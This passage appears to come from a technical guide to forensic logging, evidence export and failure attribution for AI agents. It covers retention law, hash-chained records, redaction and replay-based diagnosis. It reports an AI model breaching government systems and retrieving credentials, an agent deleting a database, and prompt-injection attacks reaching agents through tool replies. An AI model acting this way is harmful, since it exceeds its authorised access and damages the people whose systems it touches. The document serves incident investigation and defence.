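If logs had been kept for only 30 days, OpenAI would have found nothing in August. With 60-day logs, it could have saved its own evidence, but the agency's entries would have expired while OpenAI was still deciding what to send. Telling an affected party early gives it a chance to preserve its own part of the record. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

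The underlying evidence also mattered because OpenAI's account changed. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company now said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. Further review may explain the difference. An agency that had kept only the email would have been wrong about whether credentials were accessed, which it needed to know to decide which passwords to replace.

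The email also said that the model had created a small test file on the agency's server, which a hurried clean-up might delete. By 14 September, Services Australia had begun repairs and security hardening while its staff were still checking whether the vulnerability was real. Both jobs were urgent, but hardening a server before copying it can destroy traces of the intrusion.

Faster detection would reduce the need for long retention, but monitoring catches only what it is set up to recognise. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. OpenAI is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, about eleven months before Kwon's appearance in October 2026. Logs kept for six months would not have covered roughly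 the first five months of that period.

Model providers' copies may expire much sooner. According to Darinor, the published default retention period for OpenAI's API is 30 days. Terms vary by product and contract, so a team should check its own agreement and write down the expiry date of every log it would need.

### Keeping hashes for years and contents for months

Keeping everything for years would expose customers' data for that long, and Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a log a company can't legally retain is no use to an investigation. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping the hashes for years but deleting the contents sooner. The sealed readiness profile would state both retention periods, so nobody could quietly shorten them after an incident.

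At 100,000 events a day and 32 bytes per hash, the hashes take up about 1.2 GB a year, compared with roughly 250 GB for complete records in the earlier estimate. Storing one root for each batch of 100 events instead would take about 12 MB a year.

If a payload is deleted but its hash is kept, the hash can still authenticate a copy found elsewhere, such as in a customer's backup or a provider's archive. If the operator deleted its copy of the reset command after six months and the hosting company produced one two years later, the hash would show whether the two were identical. If the recorder hashes each payload together with a random value and stores that value only with the payload, deleting the payload removes the value too. Nobody can then guess short contents from the hash, but anyone who has a copy of both the payload and the value can still check it.

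This division works only if the contents last long enough for someone to discover a failure. Six months seems a sensible minimum for most agents with access to outside systems. Once an incident is known, a legal hold should override the retention schedule for the affected runs. EU data protection law can permit this, because the right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims.

### What EU law requires

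The logging, retention and reporting duties below, from the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent that deletes a database. In the Act, a "provider" develops a system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses it professionally. An agent's operator can be either or both.

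| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for the same minimum period |
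| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident |

Article 73 shortens the limit to ten days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. These deadlines didn't apply to the Medicare breach because it involved an internal model and an Australian agency. But OpenAI's email came 29 days after its security team documented the incident.

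Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A clear example would be retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt to see whether the fault disappears. The provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission. Because the rule covers investigations, it doesn't appear to prohibit an emergency pause.

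Sharif's draft log format gives 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a separate chapter from the logging rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

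None of the four articles expressly requires hashes, signatures or a copy outside the operator's control, so on their wording a company could keep its logs for six months in a file that any administrator can edit. The articles also don't expressly require a company to suspend deletion when an incident occurs, although a provider must cooperate with the authorities' investigation. The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap when an agent's work passes through several companies. Sardianos and colleagues observe that the Act is written for an operator with its own logs, but that in such cases no single party has the whole record.

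### Duties in Australia and the United States

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the Australian government plans to respond to the Medicare breach by introducing legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their AI systems. The review behind the plan also recommended clear deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. If those deadlines run from the discovery of an incident, they will not preserve logs that expire before the company discovers it.

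American state laws on advanced AI also focus on reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law requires them to keep unredacted versions of certain published documents for five years, but sets no retention period for agent logs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a 72-hour reporting deadline.

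Some laws about particular uses include a duty to preserve records. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which could include the records of an agent that screens job applicants. More generally, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. In federal courts, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a judge act against a party that lost electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. An operator whose agent has deleted a customer's database should probably expect a lawsuit from that day on and stop deleting relevant records.

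### A four-hour rehearsal

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend at least one tabletop exercise, in which the team talks through a realistic incident. That helps to settle who makes each decision, but talking won't reveal that the company never stored a log it thought it had. A practical test can be short:

1. A coordinator has an agent reset a dummy database in a test environment. She also picks an ordinary run from 84 days earlier.
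2. She gives the team the name of each affected system and an approximate time, and starts a four-hour clock.
3. The team traces the agent's credential back to the person who authorised its work. SC Media suggests two minutes as the limit for this.
4. The team carries out the seven steps for the new run and retrieves the older one from storage.
5. The coordinator secretly changes one event in one of the copies.
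6. A colleague who took no part in the response receives the copies on a clean machine. Using the outside anchors, he has to find the altered event. From an intact copy, he then has to identify the command that reset the database and say who, if anyone, approved it.

The team passes if the colleague can do this within four hours, without asking the responders for a missing file or key. The four-hour limit is arbitrary, and a company whose agents can move money may want a shorter one. If the older run has expired, the team should extend the retention period and repeat the test after another 84 days.

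## Exporting a trajectory chain and checking it

An outside investigator may receive only a file, perhaps two years after the run, by which time the operator may have replaced its recorder or gone out of business. The export bundle therefore has to contain everything she needs to read and check the record without the operator's help.

### What the bundle has to contain

| Item | Why the recipient needs it |
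|---|---|
| Events in their recorded order, with sequence numbers | To recompute the hash chain and notice missing numbers |
| Payloads, or their hashes where the operator withholds them | To read what happened, or to check a copy that turns up later |
| Inclusion proofs and batch roots | To tie each event to its batch |
| Anchor references | To fetch each root from the outside party herself |
| Public keys, with the dates when each was valid | To check signatures, including those made with keys the operator has since replaced |
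| Schema and software versions | To interpret the fields and recompute the hashes in the same way |
| Clock information: the source of the time and its known error | To match events with other organisations' logs |
| Known gaps | To separate expected omissions from unexplained ones |
| The query that selected the data, and the number of events it left out | To judge whether the selection is fair |

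Version numbers matter because a small change in the record format can make an intact record fail a check. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that version 0.105 of NovaFabric added fields to its records, and that validators from version 0.104 or earlier reject the new records. An investigator using an older validator could mistake the rejection for evidence of tampering.

Clock errors can be just as misleading. In the database example, the agent's machine recorded the reset at 14:07:32. If its clock was 40 seconds slow, the database server would have logged the dropped tables at 14:08:12. An investigator who didn't know about the error might look for a second culprit.

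### Why an authentic extract can mislead

Suppose a customer asks what the agent did to the database, and the operator exports every event that used the tool `run_script`. The bundle contains only event 4, the reset, with a valid proof. The customer would see the names of the configuration file and the setup notes among the agent's sources, but not that the file had the wrong label or that the notes recommended the script. A different query could return events 1 to 3 and leave out the deletion. An inclusion proof shows only that an event belongs to a batch, not what else the batch contains.

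A better approach is to export the short event records for the whole run and choose only which payloads to include. At 512 bytes each, the records for 1,000 events take about half a megabyte. The customer can then see the tool and time of every event whose payload the operator withheld, and request the payloads that look relevant. This reveals some information, since even a tool name such as `lookup_patient` may be sensitive.

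An operator can also mislead by choosing which runs to export. If 40 agents tried the same reset and one asked for approval first, exporting that run alone would give a false picture. The bundle should list every run in the period with its final hash, including the runs the operator leaves out. The same concern applies to the choice of transcripts from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

### OpenClaw's support bundle

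OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and control through chat applications. It records every run by default, a feature its developers call a flight recorder. The command `/export-trajectory` writes the current session to a folder that contains an ordered timeline, the transcript, the submitted prompts, the latest system prompt, the tool definitions and the software versions. The eight-field schema leaves out the system prompt and the conversation. Only the agent's owner can export a session, and must approve each export. The exporter removes recognised credentials and image data, and replaces local file paths with placeholders.

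OpenClaw keeps only the latest 10 MiB of runtime events, dropping the oldest to make room, and shortens any event longer than 256 KiB. The transcript is in a separate file, so early messages and tool calls can survive, but the context that the harness assembled for the first model calls is lost first. In a long session like Lemkin's, that context could have shown whether the model ever received the instruction to freeze the code.

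OpenClaw's documentation describes no hashes, signatures or anchors for the bundle. The files give an engineer a detailed picture of a session, but a distrustful reader can't tell whether somebody edited them. This omission is reasonable for a support and debugging tool. An operator who wanted to use the folder as evidence could hash it immediately after export and have an outside authority timestamp the hash, which would expose later edits but not earlier ones.

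### NovaFabric's evidence bundle

NovaFabric stores each run as a directory of files and exports it as a ZIP archive. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September 2026 paper on the system, the archive contains an exact copy of the run, a graph of where its data came from, the schemas, a manifest with a hash of every item, and signed statements about the run, its redaction and its data sources. A recipient can check all this with standard tools, without installing NovaFabric, so the evidence can remain usable after the project ends.

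According to the October 2026 technical report by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, a successful check shows only that the bundle is consistent with itself, unless the recipient supplies the signing key she expects. The signing key comes inside the bundle, so a forger could enclose his own. The timestamp is optional, and it counts as trusted only if the recipient has chosen to trust the authority that issued it, because anyone can set up a timestamp authority and sign whatever time they choose.

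Sealing is optional too. An operator who captures a run without sealing it has an unsigned list of file hashes. The phrase "sealed, replayable" therefore describes an optional use of NovaFabric rather than its default behavior.

Recent fixes show that an exporter's checks can miss tampering. Since version 0.107, a signature covers every file in the bundle, including the instructions for checking it. Before that, someone could have rewritten them without causing the check to fail. One of the system's own web interfaces also used to report tampered bundles as valid. Seyedkazemi Ardebili disclosed these faults himself, but he hasn't yet repeated his earlier evaluation on the current release, and the report contains no new experiments.

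"Replayable" also has a narrower meaning than it may suggest. Three of NovaFabric's five replay modes only inspect the record. One of these, "exact", reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact replay, without running anything. The "mocked" mode reruns the original command, using recorded answers in place of live ones from the model and from tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. By default, the replay fails if it departs from the recording. The fifth mode, which is experimental, lets an investigator change a model's answer and see what the agent does next.

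NovaFabric still lacks several features that matter for evidence. Planned features include an option to abort a run that NovaFabric can't seal, and an outside anchor for its ledger of checkpoints. A protocol for tracing runs across organisations is only a design idea. The capsule and bundle formats may still change, because the author won't freeze the capsule format until independent partners have approved it.

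### Following a request to another company

Suppose that company A's coding agent asks a database agent at company B, which hosts the database, to find out why the customer page is empty. The companies could link their records like this:

1. A's recorder writes the request as event A-7 and computes its hash, *h*.
2. A signs a token that allows B's agent to read the `shop` database until 15:00 in response to request *h*.
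3. A sends B the request, the token and a copy of the event record.
4. B's recorder writes event B-3, which contains *h* and the token.
5. B's agent runs the reset script, and B's recorder writes this as event B-4.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend adding a signed token to their delegation link when the agents belong to different organisations. They don't say that the token should contain *h*, but *h* is worth including because it ties the permission to one request.

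With both logs, an investigator can hash A-7, find the same value in B-3, check A's signature, and see that A allowed B's agent to read the database but not to reset it. The link also shows that A-7 came before B-3 without relying on either company's clock, since B couldn't have recorded *h* before A-7 existed.

If one company withholds its log, the remaining evidence proves less.

| Evidence available | What it proves | What remains open |
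|---|---|---|
| B's log and A's signed token | The holder of A's key granted read access for request *h* | What led A's agent to make the request |
| B's log without a token | B recorded the value *h* | Whether A made any request |
| A's log alone | A recorded a request and the authority it granted | Whether B received the request, and what B did |
| A's log and B's signed receipt | B's key holder acknowledged the request | What B did next |

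A can refuse to hand over A-7, but it can't later offer a different event in its place, because the substitute wouldn't hash to *h*. This holds only if A signed *h* or B anchored its log before the dispute. Otherwise, A could say that B made *h* up.

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, tested a similar link in a simulated chain of healthcare agents, where a doctor refers a patient, a laboratory returns a scan result and another agent submits an insurance claim. When they replaced the result behind a claim with an earlier, genuine result from the same examination, their verifier rejected the claim because its signed reference pointed to the result they had replaced. They also count a message as received only if the receiver has signed a receipt for it, even if the message was transmitted successfully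 or appears in a log.

The verifier rejected all 17 faulty bundles in its main rejection test under the strictest settings. But an operator can turn off some checks, and passing without the delegation check proves nothing about authority. Companies should agree in their contract which checks apply, before either has a reason to prefer weaker ones. The cases were synthetic, and one administrator controlled the keys of both the log and the witness meant to vouch for it, so the tests don't show how the design would work between rival companies.

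Sharif's format links agents in the other direction. The delegating agent's record identifies the agent that receives the work and contains a hash of the task description. Both kinds of link are worth using, because an investigator with either company's log can then tell which record to request from the other company.

### The state of interchange formats

Investigators can combine records from several companies more easily if the companies use the same names for the same fields. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for monitoring data, comes closest to providing a shared vocabulary, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

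OpenTelemetry's field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reports that version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and that every later release up to 1.41 made further changes. OpenTelemetry advises that existing tools built for version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default. Two tools that follow this advice can therefore put the provider's name in different fields, and a search for one field would miss every event from the other tool. The conventions also do not protect a record's integrity, so an exporter has to add hashes and signatures.

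Sharif's IETF draft, still an individual proposal, includes a hash chain. The draft allows export as JSON Lines (a text file with one record per line), as Syslog messages for existing log servers, or as a spreadsheet file. The spreadsheet version can lose optional fields, so Sharif forbids its use as the authoritative record.

Until a standard is established, investigators can use converters. AgentTrace, an early open-source forensic tool, converts seven kinds of log into one schema and reports missing entries separately from edited ones. It signs its manifests with a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. Such signatures are adequate within a team but are weak evidence in a dispute. Its published tests use only synthetic data.

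Conversion also changes an event's bytes, so the converted copy no longer matches the original hash. An operator should export the original records unchanged and include any converted version as a reading copy.

### Opening three events in a thousand

An auditor who is investigating three events has no need to read the other 997, which may contain customers' messages. Bindschaedler and colleagues make this separation possible by encrypting each payload with its own key. They derive the keys in two stages with HKDF, a standard function that makes new keys from a secret and can't be run backwards:

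- batch key: *K*<sub>t</sub> = HKDF(*master secret*, *batch number t*)
- event key: *k*<sub>t,i</sub> = HKDF(*K*<sub>t</sub>, *event identifier i*)

The operator gives the auditor three event keys, along with the encrypted payloads, event records and inclusion proofs. She cannot use these to compute the key for any other event. For each of the three events, she decrypts the payload, hashes the result and compares it with the payload hash in the event record. She then uses the inclusion proof to check that the record belongs to an anchored batch.

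Anyone with a batch key can compute the key for every event in that batch, because the event identifiers aren't secret. With batches of 100, a court order for one batch key could expose 99 events unrelated to the case. The master secret gives access to every batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme protects privacy only when the operator and the auditor cooperate.

The operator could instead give every event its own random key, which would take up only as much space as a hash. A court could still order the operator to hand over all the keys, but anyone who obtained a single key could open only one event with it.

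### Redacting and erasing without breaking the seal

If an operator removes a customer's name from a sealed payload, the payload's hash changes, and an honest redaction looks like tampering. One solution is to hash each field separately. For a field with value *v*<sub>j</sub>, the recorder picks a random value *s*<sub>j</sub> and computes

*f*<sub>j</sub> = H(*s*<sub>j</sub> ‖ *v*<sub>j</sub>)

and then hashes all the field hashes together to get the payload hash. To hide the second field, the operator hands over *f*<sub>2</sub> in place of *s*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>. The recipient can still compute the payload hash, but she can't read the field.

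The random value stops her from guessing a short field, such as a date of birth, from its hash. The design of Bindschaedler and colleagues may allow such guessing, because the readable event record contains a hash of the unencrypted payload and they mention no random value. Someone who could predict the rest of a payload could test guesses at the missing part against that hash. Sharif's optional fingerprint of an event's full content has the same problem, and he recommends keeping the fingerprint even after erasing the content.

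NovaFabric removes secrets before it seals the run, which keeps the hashes valid but relies on the scanner to find every secret. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the scanner can miss passwords and database connection strings, which the configuration file in the database example would contain. OpenClaw likewise warns that its redaction can't recognise every secret. NovaFabric also stores full prompts and model responses at every capture setting, even "minimal", and includes them in the exported copy. Somebody should therefore read a bundle before it leaves the company, since it may still contain secrets.

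Erasing personal data at a customer's request is harder, because copies may exist in backups and earlier exports. If the recorder encrypted the data, the operator can destroy the key and leave the encrypted text in place, so the hashes stay valid. Copies elsewhere become unreadable too, unless someone has already decrypted them or kept the key.

Deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event under the two-stage scheme above, because the operator can derive the key again from the batch key, and the batch key from the master secret. To erase the event, the operator would have to destroy both the batch key and the master secret, and preserve the other keys separately. Operators who expect erasure requests should use independent keys from the start.

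NovaFabric has an experimental feature that gives each person a separate encryption key. If the operator names the person when the run starts, NovaFabric uses that key to encrypt the person's identifier and any personal data it detects. Destroying the key makes them unreadable. The feature doesn't cover images and other binary files, or runs captured from inside an agent framework. A legal hold on any run currently blocks every erasure, so one long lawsuit could delay unrelated customers' erasure requests.

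Sharif uses a "tombstone" instead. The operator destroys the record's content but keeps its identifier, its timestamp and the hash of the original. The next event's link no longer matches the altered record, so the verifier compares the link with the saved hash and accepts the break. A dishonest operator could use this to hide evidence, for example by replacing the record of the database reset with a tombstone marked as a privacy request, and the chain would still pass. It's safer to leave the short event record untouched, delete only the payload, and add a signed entry that records who approved the deletion and why.

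### The recipient's checks

The recipient should establish whether the record is intact before she interprets it.

1. Get the operator's key fingerprint, the recorder's identity and the location of the anchors from a contract or another source outside the bundle.
2. Hash the bundle on arrival, compare the hash with the custody record, and work on a copy on an isolated machine.
3. Check that every file in the manifest is present and matches its hash, and that there are no unlisted files.
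4. Check the signatures, and whether each key was valid when the operator used it. This requires up-to-date information about withdrawn keys.
5. Recompute the event hashes, the chain and the inclusion proofs, then compare the batch roots with anchors fetched directly from the outside party.
6. Compare the incident, dates and run identifiers with the request. An operator could send an older bundle that is perfectly valid but concerns a different run.
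7. Look for missing sequence numbers, compare them with the list of known gaps, and run the selection query again if the full set of event records is available.
8. Decrypt the disclosed payloads and check their hashes.
9. Follow each delegation link, and compare the main actions with a record kept by someone else, such as the database server's log.

| Result | When it applies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
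| Verified | Every check passes, and the bundle contains everything requested | Begin the analysis, remembering that some events may never have reached the recorder |
| Altered | A hash, signature or proof fails | Rule out a converted file or the wrong software version, then ask for another copy and an explanation |
| Incomplete | The available evidence passes, but an event, payload, key or linked log is missing | Request the missing item and limit the conclusions to what remains |

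*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a protocol for cooperation between independent agents. The verifier checks each record for damage before interpreting it and rejects any that are damaged. For an intact record, it reports that the events are consistent, that they show a specific problem, or that the evidence is inconclusive. In 240 test runs, it identified the planted problem in all 120 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the other 120. When the researchers stopped it from using the links between records, it returned "inconclusive" for all 240 runs, as its rules require.

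These results show the verifier handles the cases it was designed for. The researchers wrote the rules and the scenarios themselves, and they didn't test the verifier by systematically tampering with finished records. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since checking a record with 1,000 hashed items took a median of about 31 milliseconds.

A recipient may be able to verify some events in a bundle but not others. If event 3 were missing from the database example, she could still use event 4, which has its own inclusion proof, to establish that the agent ran the reset script, but she couldn't read the setup notes that recommended it. If a copy of event 3 turned up later, she could check it against the hash stored in event 4.

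## Finding causes from the record

A verified bundle shows what an agent did, but an investigator can't tell from reading it which steps caused a failure and which merely came before it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 9,199 test runs in which an attack on an agent succeeded. The malicious instructions arrived in an outside service's reply in 84.9% of these runs, and in local files, memory or tool descriptions in the rest. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the instructions through an outside service, so the 84.9% mostly reflects how the tests were built and gives little reason to distrust outside services more than the other sources.

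### From timeline to cause in four steps

The deleted database shows how an investigator can get from a list of events to a cause she can defend.

1. Put the events in order, using sequence numbers and delegation links where timestamps are too coarse. In the example, the agent finished each call before it started the next.
2. Link the harmful action to the content and the authority behind it. In the example, the links lead back to the setup notes and to the configuration file with the wrong label.
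3. Find the first wrong step. The agent's first mistake was event 2, the faulty query that returned no rows. The wrong label is older than the run.
4. Test by replay whether changing that step averts the harm. Restore the state before event 2, put in a correct query, and let the same agent continue many times. Repeat this with the original query as a control.

Suppose the agent deletes the table in 19 of 20 control runs but in 4 of 20 runs with the corrected query. The correction lowers the deletion rate by 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 88. That is good evidence that the original query helped cause the deletion.

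The investigator should test the label in the same way. With the right label, the guardrail would have blocked the script or asked a person to approve it, so correcting the label could also save the table. If it does, the query and the label are both causes, because fixing either one would have prevented the deletion. An investigator who stops at the first successful replay may fix the query and leave the label wrong.

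### What the query test measured

Structured fields help most with the second step. In the search test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, all the events returned by structured queries were relevant, compared with 1.3% of those returned by text searches for guardrail checks and 7.7% for delegation. In another scenario, a text search for "staging" returned two events, one of them relevant, while the structured query returned only the relevant one.

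The comparison favors the structured queries, partly because the researchers chose the failures, the queries and a weak baseline themselves. The two guardrail searches also weren't equivalent, because the text search looked for any mention of a policy evaluation or guardrail, whereas the structured query looked for one rule by name, `destructive_command_check`. If the plain log contained that name, a text search for it might have done nearly as well.

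The researchers also report that structured queries recovered the full "causal chain" of a planted attack, and that plain logs weren't enough to recover it because they lacked links between events. But a link to the previous event shows only which event came first. An agent may read a malicious page at event 6 and delete a file at event 7 for unrelated reasons.

### Locating the decisive error

The third step takes the most reading, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step in a trajectory that introduces the error responsible for the failure. To apply this definition, an investigator must already know which error was responsible, and finding that out is most of the difficulty.

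The standard starting point is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at identifying the step is about 14%. In *AgenTracer*, a small trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the benchmark by up to 18.18%.

Later datasets are larger or record more of each run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full execution traces and environments that researchers can run again. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only injected errors that turned success into failure, so each failure's labeled cause was tested by experiment.

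*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on planted and natural failures. In the 216 planted runs, an agent chose the wrong record and a later step changed it. With the full trace, the models found the origin in 33.8% to 97.2% of these cases. On 218 natural failures from TraceElephant, the same models found the marked step in only 9.6% to 24.3%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since the researchers cut the middle out of long requests. The gap is still a good reason not to expect the planted-error scores in a real investigation.

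Some of the gap may also come from the labels. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that annotator agreement on the decisive step was 0.91 for customer service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If people who read the whole run disagree about the decisive step, a model that picks a different step from the label isn't necessarily wrong.

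Labels can also attribute a failure to the wrong component. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels attribute 4 of these 25 failures to the coordinating agent and 21 to another agent, usually the web surfer. Someone who followed those labels would have tried to repair an agent when the fault was in the harness.

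High scores need checking too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, is right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. Many of those failures are omissions, where the agent gives up before doing something it should have done. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that published scores on Who&When are often not comparable, because some methods have to name both the agent and the step across all 184 runs, while others name only the step in a subset of 126.

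### Which fields a reader needs

Zhu and Pu also removed parts of the record to see which parts the models needed. When they kept only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still detected nearly every failure but found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. About 99% of their answers named the step where the damage became visible, which in the database example would be the reset command.

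Removing the content of the agent's decision (which record it chose, and how it referred to it) reduced accuracy to zero for all five models. This is partly due to the test design, because the researchers made the faults in pairs that looked identical without that content, so no reader could have got more than one of each pair right. Removing the information that connected the choice to an actual record lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. A flight recorder's intent and context provenance fields hold this kind of information, so an operator who needs to save space should drop them last.

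The most worrying result is that models often named a single origin when the evidence could not identify one. Zhu and Pu gave them pairs of runs with different origins but the same visible evidence, and told them to say so if the evidence was insufficient. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 in 87.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. When the models were told to eliminate other explanations first, the rate fell to 38.9% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Opus 5, but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek and Qwen.

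Investigators already use models to help read long records, as some did after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. A model's confident answer is weak evidence that the record contains an answer. Before relying on the model's answer, an investigator could delete the decisive evidence from a copy of the record and check whether the model still identifies a cause.

### Judging a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

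Replay makes it possible to score a diagnosis without a label. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, apply product recalls and book damaged stock. They collected 62 runs, averaging 66 steps, in which an agent failed consistently.

A second model reads the failed run and may replace the action at one step. The software restores the exact state before that step and lets the original agent continue from there, five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

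The control matters because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives a step full responsibility if any one of several proposed replacements leads to success. If a restarted agent had a 27.7% chance of success each time, five useless replacements would produce at least one success 80% of the time. CausalFlow has a separate validation stage after scoring, but an investigator who used only the scoring rule would wrongly blame many steps.

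The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs.

In one run, the agent's success varied widely with the diagnosis. The agent had calculated a customer's compensation, but its email to him left out something the task required. Eight models rewrote the email at step 43, and after each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. A ninth model chose the same step, and the agent again succeeded in four of five. Claude Fable 5.1 went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it had skipped, which worked in three of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed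 the amount of a refund at step 42, and every attempt failed, although the agent succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action at that step.

A step where a repair works is not necessarily the step that caused the failure, because Canale and Soulis credit any intervention that works, even one made long after the original mistake. They also found that agreeing with other models about the decisive step was a poor guide to repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth at repair. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. An investigator should ask a model for its diagnosis more than once and treat each answer as a hypothesis to test by replaying the run.

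### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source tool estimates how much the outcome depends on each step. It can change a step in a recorded run in five ways: resample the agent's action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or swap the model from that step on.

To examine step *k*, the tool keeps every earlier action as recorded, has the same model choose again at step *k*, and runs the agent forward many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the run could still have gone well from that point.

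An early step can have a high score without being the cause, because choosing again there also means choosing again at every later step, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

Suppose that having the agent choose again at event 2 of the database example avoids the deletion in 60% of continuations, at event 3 in 40%, and at event 4 in none. The point of commitment is then event 3, when the agent opened the setup notes. Reading the notes was reasonable, so the point of commitment need not be an error, but finding it gives the investigator a reason to check what the notes said.

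Testing steps one at a time also fails when two of them cause harm only in combination. Each looks fully responsible when tested while the other stays bad, so their measured effects add up to about twice the actual harm. Shah divides responsibility between the steps using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. This value is the average harm a step adds over every order in which the steps could be added.

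In an artificial case where the harm needed two bad steps, the tool gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909 and the correct value was 0.91, which shows that the arithmetic works. But Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known answers and demonstrated it only with simulated tools, so its accuracy on real agent failures is unknown.

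### When replay fails

A replay is informative only if an unchanged replay behaves like the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several replay-based methods and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement between the two. Shah's tool is designed to report how often replayed actions match the originals, but his paper gives no figure.

Hosted models are one obstacle to exact replay. The provider may have replaced the model since the incident, and even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently, because its calculations can depend on which other requests it is processing at the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls gave identical results. The sample is small, but it suggests that investigators will probably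 need to compare rates over many replays of a hosted model, and can hope for exact reproduction only on a machine they control.

Randomness outside the model is easier to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a fixed script in place of a model in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They took snapshots of 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots omitted the position in the random number sequence, so every copy restarted from the same wrong place. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

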